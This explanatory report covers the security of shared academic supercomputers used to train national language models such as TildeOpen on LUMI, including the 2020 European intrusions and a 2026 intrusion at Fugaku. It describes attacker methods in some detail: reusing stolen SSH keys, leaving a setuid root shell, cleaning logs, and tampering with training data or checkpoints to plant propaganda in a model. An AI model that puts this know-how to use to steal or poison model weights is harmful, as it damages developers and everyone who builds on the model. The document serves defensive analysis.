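# Security of shared academic supercomputers used to train national language models

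## How a national language model is trained on a shared supercomputer

A national language model is built at least partly with public money to serve the languages and institutions of a particular country or region. Commercial models learn mostly from English text, so they perform worse in smaller languages. Training an alternative takes hundreds of GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) for weeks or months, and few universities or small companies own that many. Developers therefore apply for time on public supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, the Jülich centre's machines in Germany, ABCI in Japan, and Alps in Switzerland, where the Swiss model Apertus was trained. They share these machines with thousands of researchers from unrelated fields.

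Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and anyone who changes them can change how it behaves for all later users. How easy it is to copy or change them depends on where they are stored during training and who else has access to those locations.

### One training run on LUMI

TildeOpen, a language model from the Latvian company Tilde, covers 34 European languages and has 30 billion parameters (weights). Tilde won its computing time in the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the contest drew 94 proposals, and the four winners shared €1 million and eight million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) on LUMI and on Leonardo in Italy. Tilde's share was two million GPU-hours on LUMI, according to LUMI's announcement of the finished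 model.

A new user first gets an account, then sets up an SSH key, logs in and moves data onto the machine, in the order given in LUMI's *Get Started* guide. SSH is the standard program for typing commands on a remote computer over an encrypted connection. An SSH key consists of a public file, which the user gives to the computing centre, and a private file, which the user keeps on a laptop. At login, the laptop signs a message with the private file and the server checks the signature against the public file, so the private file never crosses the network.

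That check proves only that the person logging in has the private key file. *Accessing LUMI*, a guide from the Finnish research institute VTT, warns that anyone who steals a private key can pose as its owner. A passphrase helps because it encrypts the key file on the user's laptop. LuxProvide, which runs Luxembourg's MeluXina supercomputer, tells its users to set one, since otherwise someone who steals a laptop can log in to every machine its owner can. However, a centre cannot tell whether a user has followed this advice.

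The key lets its owner connect to a login node, a shared computer reachable from the internet, where users manage files and prepare jobs. Heavy computing runs on separate computers called compute nodes. To use them, the user submits a script to the scheduler, often a program called Slurm, asking for a certain number of nodes for a certain number of hours. The scheduler starts the job when enough nodes are free.

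Jobs share hardware with other users' jobs to varying degrees. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran simulated training jobs on Alps, LUMI, Leonardo and Jülich's JUPITER, partly on reserved sections and partly through the ordinary queue. In the ordinary queue, Slurm picks the nodes, and the job's traffic runs over the same network as everyone else's. The study measured speed and did not look for data leaks. LUMI also allows users to share a single node, and therefore forbids them to log in to compute nodes directly. Slurm limits what each user can see on a shared node, and a direct SSH login would bypass that limit, according to the course page *Exercises 1* (2026).

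A training run like TildeOpen's is too large for a fraction of a node. LUMI's GPU section has 2,978 nodes with four AMD MI250X modules each. Every module contains two processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so a node effectively has eight GPUs. These figures come from *How LLM models are trained on LUMI* (Kallio, 2024), a talk from CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts the machine. During training, memory must hold the weights, the corrections to them and the optimizer's state, which is a set of running averages kept for every weight. These don't fit in one processor's memory, so developers split the model across several.

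*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes training on 768 MI250X modules, or 1,536 processors, arranged as 192 parallel copies of the model, each split across eight processors. Eight processors make one node. If the team placed the pieces in the usual way, each of 192 nodes held all the model's weights in its GPU memory throughout the job. At each step, the copies processed different text, combined their corrections and applied the same adjustment. Each step covered about 4.7 million tokens (word fragments), so the full two trillion tokens took some 424,000 steps. The run used about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly 80 days of continuous work on 768 modules, within a project that lasted just over a year.

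The training text, software, results and checkpoints are all stored on the parallel file system, such as Lustre, which every node can read and write at the same time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer's state, from which a run can resume after a job reaches its time limit or a node fails. Developers also return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong. Tilde's team lowered two settings after frequent jumps in the training error, a change that usually involves stopping the run and restarting it from a checkpoint. At 16 bits per weight, TildeOpen's weights alone take up about 60 gigabytes, and a full checkpoint is several times larger.

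When training ends, the developers copy the final weights off the machine and upload them. TildeOpen's developers released it on Hugging Face, a public repository for models, under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits any use that credits the source.

### What needs protecting

LUMI has served many other developers. Kallio lists the Finnish-led models Poro and Viking, and OLMo, an English-language model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) introduced a model for Finnish, English and program code. Viking extends the approach to the other Nordic languages. The University of Oslo and the National Library of Norway used LUMI for three Norwegian models, according to LUMI. Some projects now use several supercomputers. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European consortium, announced more than ten million GPU-hours on four of them. Unbabel's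 *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) describes another three million for generating training text in 40 languages.

| Model | Developer | Machine | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen, 30B | Tilde (Latvia) | LUMI | CC-BY-4.0 | LUMI |
| Viking, 7B, 13B and 33B | TurkuNLP group at the University of Turku, Silo AI, HPLT project | LUMI | Apache 2.0 | Hugging Face |
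| Poro, 34B | Silo AI, University of Turku and partners | LUMI | Open model | Kallio |
| Three Norwegian models, about 7B | University of Oslo, National Library of Norway | LUMI | Published | LUMI |
| OpenEuroLLM | European consortium | LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 | Open source, in development | OpenEuroLLM |
| EuroLLM | Unbabel and partners | Leonardo (for synthetic training text) | Open source | Unbabel |

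Every model listed here has been or should be published at the end of its project, so keeping it secret has limited value. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose security scale appears below, sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Viking had almost no secret period, because its developers released a version after training on 1.3 trillion of the planned two trillion tokens.

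Some models trained on shared supercomputers may stay private. ANSA (2024) reported that the Grand Challenge winners could either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so a winner who chose the findings could keep the weights. Tilde intends to continue fine-tuning TildeOpen (training it further on narrower data) for business purposes, and its chief executive has said that this needs infrastructure like LUMI. A version for a paying customer may never become public, and its weights would then need protection for as long as they have commercial value.

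Tampering is a problem for all of these models, and publishing them makes it worse. Tilde offers its model to governments, institutions and businesses as a base for their own models, so a change someone made secretly before the upload would pass into those too. One plausible motive is to spread propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked web domains linked to Russian state propaganda, sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topic clusters and removed the clusters on subjects such as geopolitics and war, which together made up about 5% of the Russian documents. An intruder with write access to the training data would only need to restore some of the removed text.

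### Why research machines are open

A shared research computer is run differently from a bank's computers, partly because of who uses it. LUMI belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and shares supercomputers, and CSC runs it in Finland. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), a study of Norwegian models, acknowledges Norway and its agency Sigma2 for providing time on LUMI. The machine's users therefore work for employers in many countries, and nearly all of them work remotely.

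Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) observe in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that users may value security only so far as it does not slow the machine. A protective measure that reduced performance by 5% would have lost Tilde 75,000 GPU-hours. Centres often keep firewalls out of the path of large data transfers to avoid slowing them. A malware scanner built for one laptop cannot check a petabyte of files in a reasonable time.

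Users also bring their own programs. Because they know best how to tune this software to unusual hardware, they constantly modify and recompile it and share it between teams. Tilde trained its model with GPT-NeoX, an open-source framework. According to Guo and colleagues, users generally put fixing slowdowns ahead of finding security weaknesses. Allowing only approved software would make a centre safer, but much of the research it exists for would become slow or impossible.

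### NIST's four zones

Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones. The access zone contains the login nodes, the data transfer nodes and any web portals. Only this zone connects directly to outside networks, so an attacker with a guessed password or a stolen key starts here. Users share these nodes and can see commands that others have issued. The machines resemble ordinary servers, so ordinary security tools work on them. Guo and colleagues recommend multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password or key.

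The management zone contains the scheduler, the configuration servers and the logs. Administrators reach it over a management network, which should be closed to users and the public. The scheduler needs high privileges because it acts on behalf of every user, so any flaw in it is valuable to an attacker. The attacker wants root, the administrator account of a Linux system, which is not bound by ordinary file permissions. Guo and colleagues warn that root on a single compute node may, depending on the configuration, amount to root on the whole machine. They add that file permissions and the operating systems enforcing them are often the only barrier between one user and another. For a developer with unreleased checkpoints on the disks, this is probably the most important warning in the guide, because a single flaw in one node's operating system could remove that barrier.

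In the computing zone, tenants (user groups that share hardware but whose work should stay separate) use the same nodes in turn. A finished job can leave data in memory or on the GPUs. Resetting GPUs and rebooting nodes between jobs removes this data but takes computing time, and Guo and colleagues recommend that centres balance security against this lost time. The fast network also lets nodes read each other's memory directly, bypassing the core of the operating system and its protections.

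The storage zone holds the parallel file system and the archives. The nodes that attach the file system usually enforce its access rules, so a rogue computer that manages to attach it controls all the data. Encrypting data with a user's or group's own key separates it from other users' data, which encrypting the whole file system does not do. Guo and colleagues write that such keys shut out even the administrators. That seems too strong for a training run, because the job needs the key or the decrypted data in memory while it works, and someone with root access on that node could look for it there.

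Their guide sets no requirements. A second NIST document, SP 800-234, is closer to a checklist. NIST published a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 4 May 2026, according to its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page. The document is an overlay, a set of adjustments that fit a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from NIST's moderate baseline, the middle of its three standard sets of controls, and adapt 60 controls to supercomputers. They list protecting AI models among their reasons. The overlay is American guidance, so a centre in Finland or Japan can choose whether to adopt it.

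### RAND's five security levels

NIST's zones show where an attacker could go, while RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, is based on how capable the attacker is. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could manage each, and drew up a set of defences for every level. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
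|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, fairly frequent updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, software interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
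| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, and considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

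The scale needs some care when applied to an academic centre. RAND wrote it for companies with frontier models and expected the weights to run to terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice. TildeOpen's 60 gigabytes could be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in under a minute. RAND also addressed its measures to the organisation that develops the model, but Tilde does not run LUMI's login nodes or hold its root account. The scale covers only theft and excludes integrity, the protection against tampering, so a high level gives no assurance of integrity, which matters for every model in the table above.

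Even so, it is specific enough to be useful. The SL1 list includes multi-factor login, so a centre that lets users log in with only an SSH key lacks one item at the lowest level. SL2 does not account for insiders, and on a shared machine the other users already have access. SL3 requires dedicated devices for the weights, so a file system shared by all users does not qualify. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that is stricter than the moderate baseline of NIST's overlay.

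RAND made small corrections to the 2024 report in June of that year and has since extended the scheme to research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five parallel levels for protecting it. Because someone can reveal know-how in a short conversation, its protection depends far more on people than on machines.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is designed for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion, and it aims to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Under the draft, the weights stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Only signed and tested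 code runs there, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth holds even if the other defences fail. A centre whose users compile their own programs and log in from abroad cannot work under those rules, so it makes sense to measure such a centre only against SL1 to SL4.

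## The May 2020 intrusions into European computing centres

In May 2020, intruders with stolen SSH credentials broke into academic supercomputers in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. The centres shut their users out for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), a paper on isolating users from one another, calls this the most egregious breach of such systems. It understates the length of the outages, which it gives as "hours and perhaps days". Nobody has publicly established who the intruders were, what they wanted or how they gained control of the machines.

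### The warning and the shutdowns

The first intrusions probably happened months before anyone raised the alarm. According to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*, the operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, thought the attacks might have begun on 9 January with a stolen user account, which the intruders then used to obtain root access.

The warning reached Britain through the manufacturer Cray. Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told the British branch, which told the team running ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh. James Davenport, the mathematician and computer scientist who led the response at the University of Bath, describes this chain in his first-hand account, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). ARCHER's operators give a similar account in an appendix to their *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*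 (2020), where Simpson, Whiting and colleagues write that Cray/HPE found traces of an exploit on ARCHER after another site had warned the company about it.

Edinburgh took ARCHER offline on Monday 11 May. On the same day bwHPC, the academic computing network of Baden-Württemberg, closed five systems, according to WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site. bwHPC's notice to users, *IT security incident*, lists Hawk in Stuttgart and two Karlsruhe machines among them. By Wednesday, ARCHER's team was telling users to change their passwords and SSH keys, and described a "major issue across the academic community", according to Duo's *Attacks Knock Supercomputing Sites Offline*.

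On Thursday 14 May, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich closed outside access to all its machines, according to LMU's *NOTE* (2020) to its researchers. The Swiss national centre CSCS, which now runs Alps, shut down the same day. Jülich then shut down JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS, at least three days after its warning had reached Edinburgh.

The intruders may also have reached Barcelona, the home of the MareNostrum machines. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* attributes this claim to Felix von Leitner, a German security researcher and blogger. Von Leitner had contacts among the affected researchers. BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack* cites his blog for a Jülich source's remark that staff had found a backdoor on several machines there. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that somebody in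 Spain had uploaded the intruders' malware to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. The upload is consistent with an intrusion somewhere in Spain, but the Barcelona case remains unconfirmed.

Some supercomputers kept running jobs after they were closed to users. LRZ's SuperMUC-NG did so, although nobody outside could fetch the results. Isambard, a regional machine in the west of England, ran queued jobs until the Wednesday morning, when its operators cleared the remaining jobs and began patching, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

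Reopening took much longer. ARCHER came back on 21 May, when Taurus in Dresden and Hawk in Stuttgart still had no restart date, according to Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*. CSCS let its users back in on 27 May (CSCS, 2020). On 1 June, LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, was still promising access within days, but only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. so that staff could watch for trouble (LRZ, *Supercomputers offline across Europe*, 2020). Two KIT machines in Karlsruhe returned in mid-June (KIT, 2020). The longest outage on record was at the University of Duisburg-Essen, where magnitUDE resumed restricted operation only in September (UDE, *IT security*, 2020).

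| Machine or centre | Closed | Reopened | Time offline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | 9 days | Davenport |
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May | 10 days | Simpson and colleagues |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | 27 May | 13 days | CSCS |
| SuperMUC-NG, LRZ | 14 May | June, limited hours | More than 2 weeks | LRZ |
| bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II, Karlsruhe | 11 May | Mid-June, with restrictions | About 5 weeks | KIT |
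| magnitUDE, Duisburg-Essen | May | September, with restrictions | More than 3 months | UDE |

### How the intruders moved between centres

A British scientist typically starts on a university's own cluster, then moves up to a regional machine and later to the national one. Davenport says that heavy users and their research students have accounts on as many machines as they can get. Some users had left private SSH keys on the clusters, which makes it easy to log in from one to another or copy data between them. Some of those keys had no passphrase.

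An intruder who could read such a user's files could also learn which other machines the user logged in to. SSH records every machine the user has connected to in a file called known_hosts, so that it can detect an impostor machine later. A second file, config, stores shortcuts that can include a remote machine's address, the username there, which key to use, and sometimes how to get behind a firewall through an intermediate computer. Together with an unprotected key, these files contain everything needed for the next login.

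In a statement of 21 May, quoted by Duo, LRZ blamed two circumstances. Users had accounts on compromised systems at other centres, with private keys that had an empty passphrase, and a software error let anyone with an ordinary login become an administrator. Either problem alone would have done limited damage. The intruders used stolen keys to move from centre to centre, and on each new machine they could use the software error to get more users' keys.

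The intruders also collected credentials in a way that passphrases do not prevent, because a passphrase typed on a machine that someone else controls is no longer secret. Kent Engström (2020), in *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*, told users of the Swedish centre NSC that intruders with raised privileges had recorded the credentials people used for outgoing SSH connections. Engström therefore advised against keeping even encrypted private keys on clusters and recommended agent forwarding, in which a program on the user's laptop signs the login requests and the key stays there. This is safer, but someone with root on the cluster can still use the forwarded connection while it is open.

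It is unclear how the intruders got their first credentials. According to WeLiveSecurity, EGI, a federation that coordinates computing for European research, could not confirm how they did. EGI traced logins to networks at a university in Kraków, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the China Science and Technology Network. Those networks were also compromised, so the addresses are weak evidence of where the intruders were, and Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence for blaming China. Intruders stole SSH keys again in Japan in 2026.

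### Why root on one login node endangers everyone

On 13 May the British centres circulated a description of two files that an intruder had left on one of their machines. One, called .fonts, was a root shell, a command line with administrator rights. Linux lets the owner of a program mark it so that it runs with the owner's rights whoever starts it, and .fonts carried that mark. The intruder therefore had to exploit a flaw only once on each machine, and could then return through any ordinary account and become root again. The other file, .low, removed traces of the intruder from the system's logs.

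Root access on the login nodes is especially useful to an intruder because every user passes through them. File permissions do not restrict root, so the intruder can search every home directory for private keys. The intruder can also replace the SSH program with one that records what people type, which exposes even users who never stored a key there. With root, the intruder can also act as any user, and so can open that user's checkpoints on the shared file system, edit the scripts that start a training run, or submit jobs. The model's developers may lose their weights without having made a mistake, because another user of the same machine, such as a chemist, failed to use a strong passphrase.

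The damage can extend beyond the supercomputer. The University of Bath used single sign-on, so an attacker who captured a password typed on its supercomputer, Balena, could also get into the owner's e-mail and every other university service the owner could use.

### The response at the University of Bath

Balena was a small machine, with about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users, half of them students. Bath had no security incident plan for it. Jobs could run for a week, so emptying the machine for an update could take a week or more, and the university updated it only about once a year. It ran Scientific Linux 6.9, an old operating system frozen at that version, and the company that had assembled the cluster had since gone into liquidation.

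The first warning arrived at 23:23 on Monday 11 May. The cluster's manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an e-mail headed "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus", a subject line that Davenport considers too weak. On Tuesday afternoon three members of staff began working on it and asked Davenport to take charge. They found an account with onward access to Balena. At 18:04 the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had obtained root but wanted to block outgoing connections. Davenport approved the block three minutes later.

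Late that evening the team drafted a report for the incident response service for British higher education. They sent it on Wednesday morning, but it did not arrive. Davenport then learned that the mail system was classifying all messages about the incident as spam. By 14:40 the administrator had changed their mind and believed that intruders had compromised Balena. At 15:27, 40 hours after the first warning, users heard that it was offline. The team later dated the start of the attack to 3 May, so the intruders may have had access to the machine for ten days.

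Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 people at the university change their passwords, but its first online examinations were due to start on 18 May, with no IT staff on campus. Davenport decided that only people who had used Balena during the attack would have to change theirs. There was no evidence that the intruders had installed a password recorder, but nobody could rule it out. The decision seems reasonable for a university about to hold examinations, but Davenport was accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else, and he admits that the team should have been clearer about who had to change their passwords.

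The administrator had meanwhile been trying to rebuild the cluster with version 6.10 of the operating system, but had problems with a file system from a different supplier. On 20 May the team gave up and chose an updated 6.9. They did not know which flaw the intruders had used to become root, so they could not be sure that either version fixed it. Balena reopened two days later.

Davenport criticises the communication more harshly than the technical work. ARCHER heard about the attack only because a supplier had customers in both countries. Britain's regional centres then kept information within their own group, and universities without a link to that group were much worse off than Bath. A developer with checkpoints on a shared machine is even further from the source of the information, and hears of an intrusion when the centre decides to tell its users.

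### Mining or something else

On Friday 15 May, EGI's security team published a notice in which it wrote that a malicious group was attacking academic data centres "for CPU mining purposes" (quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners*, 2020). Mining means using computing power to earn cryptocurrency, in this case Monero. The notice described two incidents, which EGI thought "may or may not be correlated", according to SecurityWeek. Five days later, EGI (2020) wrote more cautiously that mining malware had affected the victims "in some instances".

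A University of Edinburgh spokesman told the press that reports of mining on ARCHER were "incorrect". Davenport and others also doubted the mining explanation and thought the mining might be camouflage. Kranzlmüller said there was no proof of either mining or the theft of coronavirus research. He argued that LRZ monitors its machines constantly and would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption.

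Part of this disagreement comes from treating two incidents as one. In EGI's first case, compromised machines contacted a server that collects the proceeds of mining. In the second, according to Cado, the intruders used files called fonts and low, and Cado describes no mining software. The intruders in Britain very probably used the same tools as those in the second case, because the digital fingerprint of the log cleaner that British centres circulated on 13 May is identical to one in Cado's list. Cado still suspected that the two cases were connected, because EGI had seen logins from the same computer in Kraków in both, and because a server at the China Science and Technology Network, an origin of the logins, appeared to share a certificate with the mining server.

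Edinburgh and EGI could therefore both have been right, but about different machines. This somewhat weakens the camouflage theory, which assumes that the miners and the intruders at places like Bath were the same people. No one has found out what the intruders at Bath wanted.

### Kobalos

*A Wild Kobalos Appears* (Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021), published by ESET in January 2021, analyses a backdoor that ESET found on supercomputers and named Kobalos. The paper traces its first confirmed use to late 2019. The program is about 25 kilobytes and gives its operators access to a machine's files and a command line. In some cases they had built it into the SSH server, so that it survived restarts and stayed inactive until a connection arrived from a particular source port. ESET scanned the internet for machines that reacted to connections from that port and warned their owners.

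The scan found only tens of infected machines, but they included supercomputers and university servers in Europe, as well as machines at a large Asian internet provider and a North American security company. One of the supercomputers had almost a petabyte of storage. On most of the infected machines that ESET investigated, the operators had also replaced the SSH program with a version that saved the username, password and destination of each outgoing connection in an encrypted file. ESET concluded that stolen credentials were one way Kobalos spread, and recommended two-factor login.

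Léveillé and Sanmillan, who worked with the security team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describe three campaigns against supercomputers between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020. The earliest used Kobalos. Another mined cryptocurrency with entirely different tools. The most widespread was the one EGI had listed as its May incident, in which investigators never identified a payload, the software that carries out the intruders' purpose. Some of the internet addresses behind the campaigns overlapped, which Léveillé and Sanmillan find odd, but the methods and level of skill differed. After months of work, they could not tell whether the three campaigns were connected or had coincided by chance.

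Kobalos should therefore not be cited as the cause of the May shutdowns, despite its similar victims and timing. It is relevant here because its developers put considerable effort into a hidden tool that could read and write files on research supercomputers, and ESET found no sign of what they used it for. That effort suggests at least the professional attackers in SL2 of RAND's scale, and possibly the spies and criminal syndicates in SL3.

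### The unidentified exploit

Press reports soon said the intruders might have gained root access through CVE-2019-15666, a flaw in the Linux kernel that had been public since 2019. The evidence for this is thin. Cado's report takes the CVE number from an anonymous post on the discussion site Slashdot. The poster claimed to work at a British computing centre and wrote that the intruders were using one or more methods, "possibly" including this flaw.

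Davenport said in June 2026 that the intruders had probably used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people who could have fixed it, and that the community outside classified circles still did not know what the exploit was. This account deserves more weight than the Slashdot post because Davenport sat in the calls with the national response team. The intruders could still have used the known flaw at some centres, since the affected centres ran different systems, some of them old, and the intruders may have used whatever worked on each.

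Prompt updates would have stopped an intruder who relied on a flaw from 2019, but they do nothing against a zero-day. To protect users' secrets from a zero-day, a centre has to rely on keeping intruders from logging in and on noticing those who do. Centres now react quickly when a flaw becomes public. EPFL in Lausanne disabled all its login nodes in April 2026, according to SCITAS's *Security Incident* (2026). LRZ closed the login nodes of its AI systems for 98 hours that May and ended all running jobs, according to LRZ's *Unscheduled Maintenance, 19 May 2026* (2026).

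### Whether anyone stole or altered research data

No centre has reported that the intruders took research data. Edinburgh said it had no evidence of any effect on research, client or personal data. LRZ said on 21 May that it had so far found no sign of anyone reading or manipulating ordinary users' data. Two weeks later, LRZ (2020) reported in its newsletter that police and prosecutors were still investigating whether the intruders had stolen or falsified anything. At Bath, Davenport told the university's leadership on 19 May that there was evidence of preparatory work by the intruders, but none "either way" on whether they had taken anything.

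Bath's version is probably the best description of the intrusions as a whole. The intruders had root access and a tool for cleaning logs, so an absence of traces is weak evidence that nothing happened. Léveillé and Sanmillan add that most of the supercomputing victims were poorly prepared for forensic work, especially tracing who had done what. If Freiburg's date of 9 January is right, investigators there also had to reconstruct four months of activity.

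Kranzlmüller gave other reasons to doubt that the intruders wanted research data. He said that the data and algorithms at LRZ are so specialised that outsiders could hardly use them, that the results appear in journals anyway, and that staff would notice a large unannounced transfer. These reasons apply only partly to a language model. Its weights run on widely available software, so a thief needs no special knowledge to use them, and copying them might not stand out among the large transfers users routinely make.

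Tampering would be harder still to detect. Before reopening ARCHER, its operators reset the local file systems to their state before the intrusion and scanned the other attached file systems for compromised files. Such a scan can find a program like .fonts, but it cannot detect changed numbers in a simulation's output or a checkpoint unless the owner recorded the file's fingerprint beforehand and kept it on another machine.

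### What the centres changed

Nearly all the centres began by revoking existing credentials. ARCHER made all its users set a new password and upload a new SSH key, and self-service requests to its helpdesk rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May. LRZ invalidated all its users' keys. HZDR, a Helmholtz research centre in Dresden, deleted every key in its central systems, including those for its code repository, according to its *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys*. TU Dresden banned empty passphrases and accepted only one modern type of key, according to its *Security Restrictions*.

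The centres chose different replacements for the old logins. Karlsruhe reopened with passwords only and barred SSH keys. Göttingen had found no traces of the intruders and stayed open, but *Information* (2020), a notice from the university's computing centre, GWDG, announced the end of password logins from the evening of 15 May, leaving keys as the only way in. The intruders could use both recorded passwords and unprotected keys, so each centre had closed one of the two routes.

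ARCHER required both a key and a password, and Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) later did the same because of the attack, according to QMUL's *SSH tutorial*. Someone who steals only the key file then cannot log in. But if a user stores the key on a compromised cluster and logs in from there, an attacker can capture both, and both work until someone changes them. By August, Karlsruhe had a stronger system in which users also entered a one-time code from an app or a small device, and the code soon expires even if an attacker records it.

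British support staff discussed this kind of login on 26 May, and some asked whether it was overkill that would "stymie research". Others replied that American centres already used it widely and that it would limit movement from one compromised system to the next. The practical difficulty was that programs that submit jobs or copy large amounts of data overnight cannot type in a code. Karlsruhe solved this with a separate class of key that works without a code but can run only a single command, which the centre's staff have to approve first.

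## The 2026 intrusions at Fugaku in Japan and Lengau in South Africa

In 2026, intruders got into Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, through a public web page. They copied SSH keys from researchers' home directories, as in the European intrusions six years earlier, and also took a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers. RIKEN, the government-backed institute that runs the machine, took it out of service on 14 November and three weeks later had not set a date for its return. Lengau, South Africa's national supercomputer, had suffered a more ordinary intrusion in May.

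Fugaku is at RIKEN's Center for Computational Science (R-CCS) in Kobe. RIKEN developed it with Fujitsu, and it has been in full operation since March 2021, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026). Universities and companies can apply for time on it. R-CCS also runs Rikyu, a newer machine for AI work with 400 nodes and 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to RIKEN (2026). A team training a language model at RIKEN today would probably choose Rikyu. Its users' details are stored in the same login system as those of Fugaku's users, so the intrusion affected them too.

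### From a status page to an administrator key

RIKEN published its first report on 16 November. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), follows it closely. The intruders started from the dashboard, a web page that showed the public how busy Fugaku was. Between 10 and 13 November they moved from there into the internal network that operators use to run the machine, and manipulated several servers. RIKEN found unauthorised programs on some of them.

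RIKEN gave a fuller account to an education ministry committee on 3 December, which GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) covers. By then RIKEN had also found scripts that someone had planted or altered, but it has not disclosed what the scripts did. Scripts on management servers can matter a great deal because operators often use them to run the same commands with administrator rights on many nodes at once.

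Xinhua and *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (Jiji Press, 2026) both reported that the intruders had hit Fugaku's "operating system", which is probably a mistranslation. The Japanese term, 運用系システム, means the systems that staff use to operate the machine, so it refers to a group of servers, not Linux.

The administrator key is the most serious loss made public. It gave administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku, and someone had taken it, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). Yoshihiro Seki, the education minister, told reporters on 17 November that RIKEN had informed the ministry of the loss three days earlier. Root access of this kind made the 2020 intrusions so dangerous. RIKEN has not disclosed which servers the key opened or whether the intruders used it.

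### Two days from confirmation to notice

The times below come from RIKEN's first report, as 日本時事新聞 reproduces them. The HPCI network links the shared computers of Japan's universities and research institutes.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Earliest date of unauthorised access |
| 12 November | RIKEN and its maintenance contractor detect suspicious traffic and start investigating |
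| 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| 13 November, 20:59 | RIKEN informs the education ministry |
| 13 November, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system through which the intruders came |
| 14 November, 04:30 | RIKEN takes Fugaku out of service and blocks outside access |
| 14 November, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces its administrative keys |
| 15 November, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the HPCI institutions |
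| 15 November, 16:18 | RIKEN e-mails users, stops all jobs and disables every user's login key |
| 16 November | RIKEN publishes its first report and informs the privacy regulator |

The intruders were inside for about two days before anyone noticed odd traffic, and RIKEN took another day to confirm the intrusion. It then needed five and a half hours to isolate the entry point and twelve hours to close the machine. That is not especially slow for a Friday night at a centre that relies on an outside company for maintenance, but RIKEN still intends to change how it and the contractor divide the work in an emergency.

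The delay in telling users is harder to defend. They learned of the intrusion 48 hours after RIKEN confirmed it, and during that time whoever held their keys could try them at other centres without the owners knowing.

Jobs already on the machine apparently kept running until Sunday afternoon, almost 36 hours after RIKEN blocked outside access. RIKEN did not replace its administrative keys for the first 16 of those hours. A planted script can run even when nobody outside can log in, so a checkpoint from that weekend is less trustworthy than one from the week before.

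### The stolen credentials

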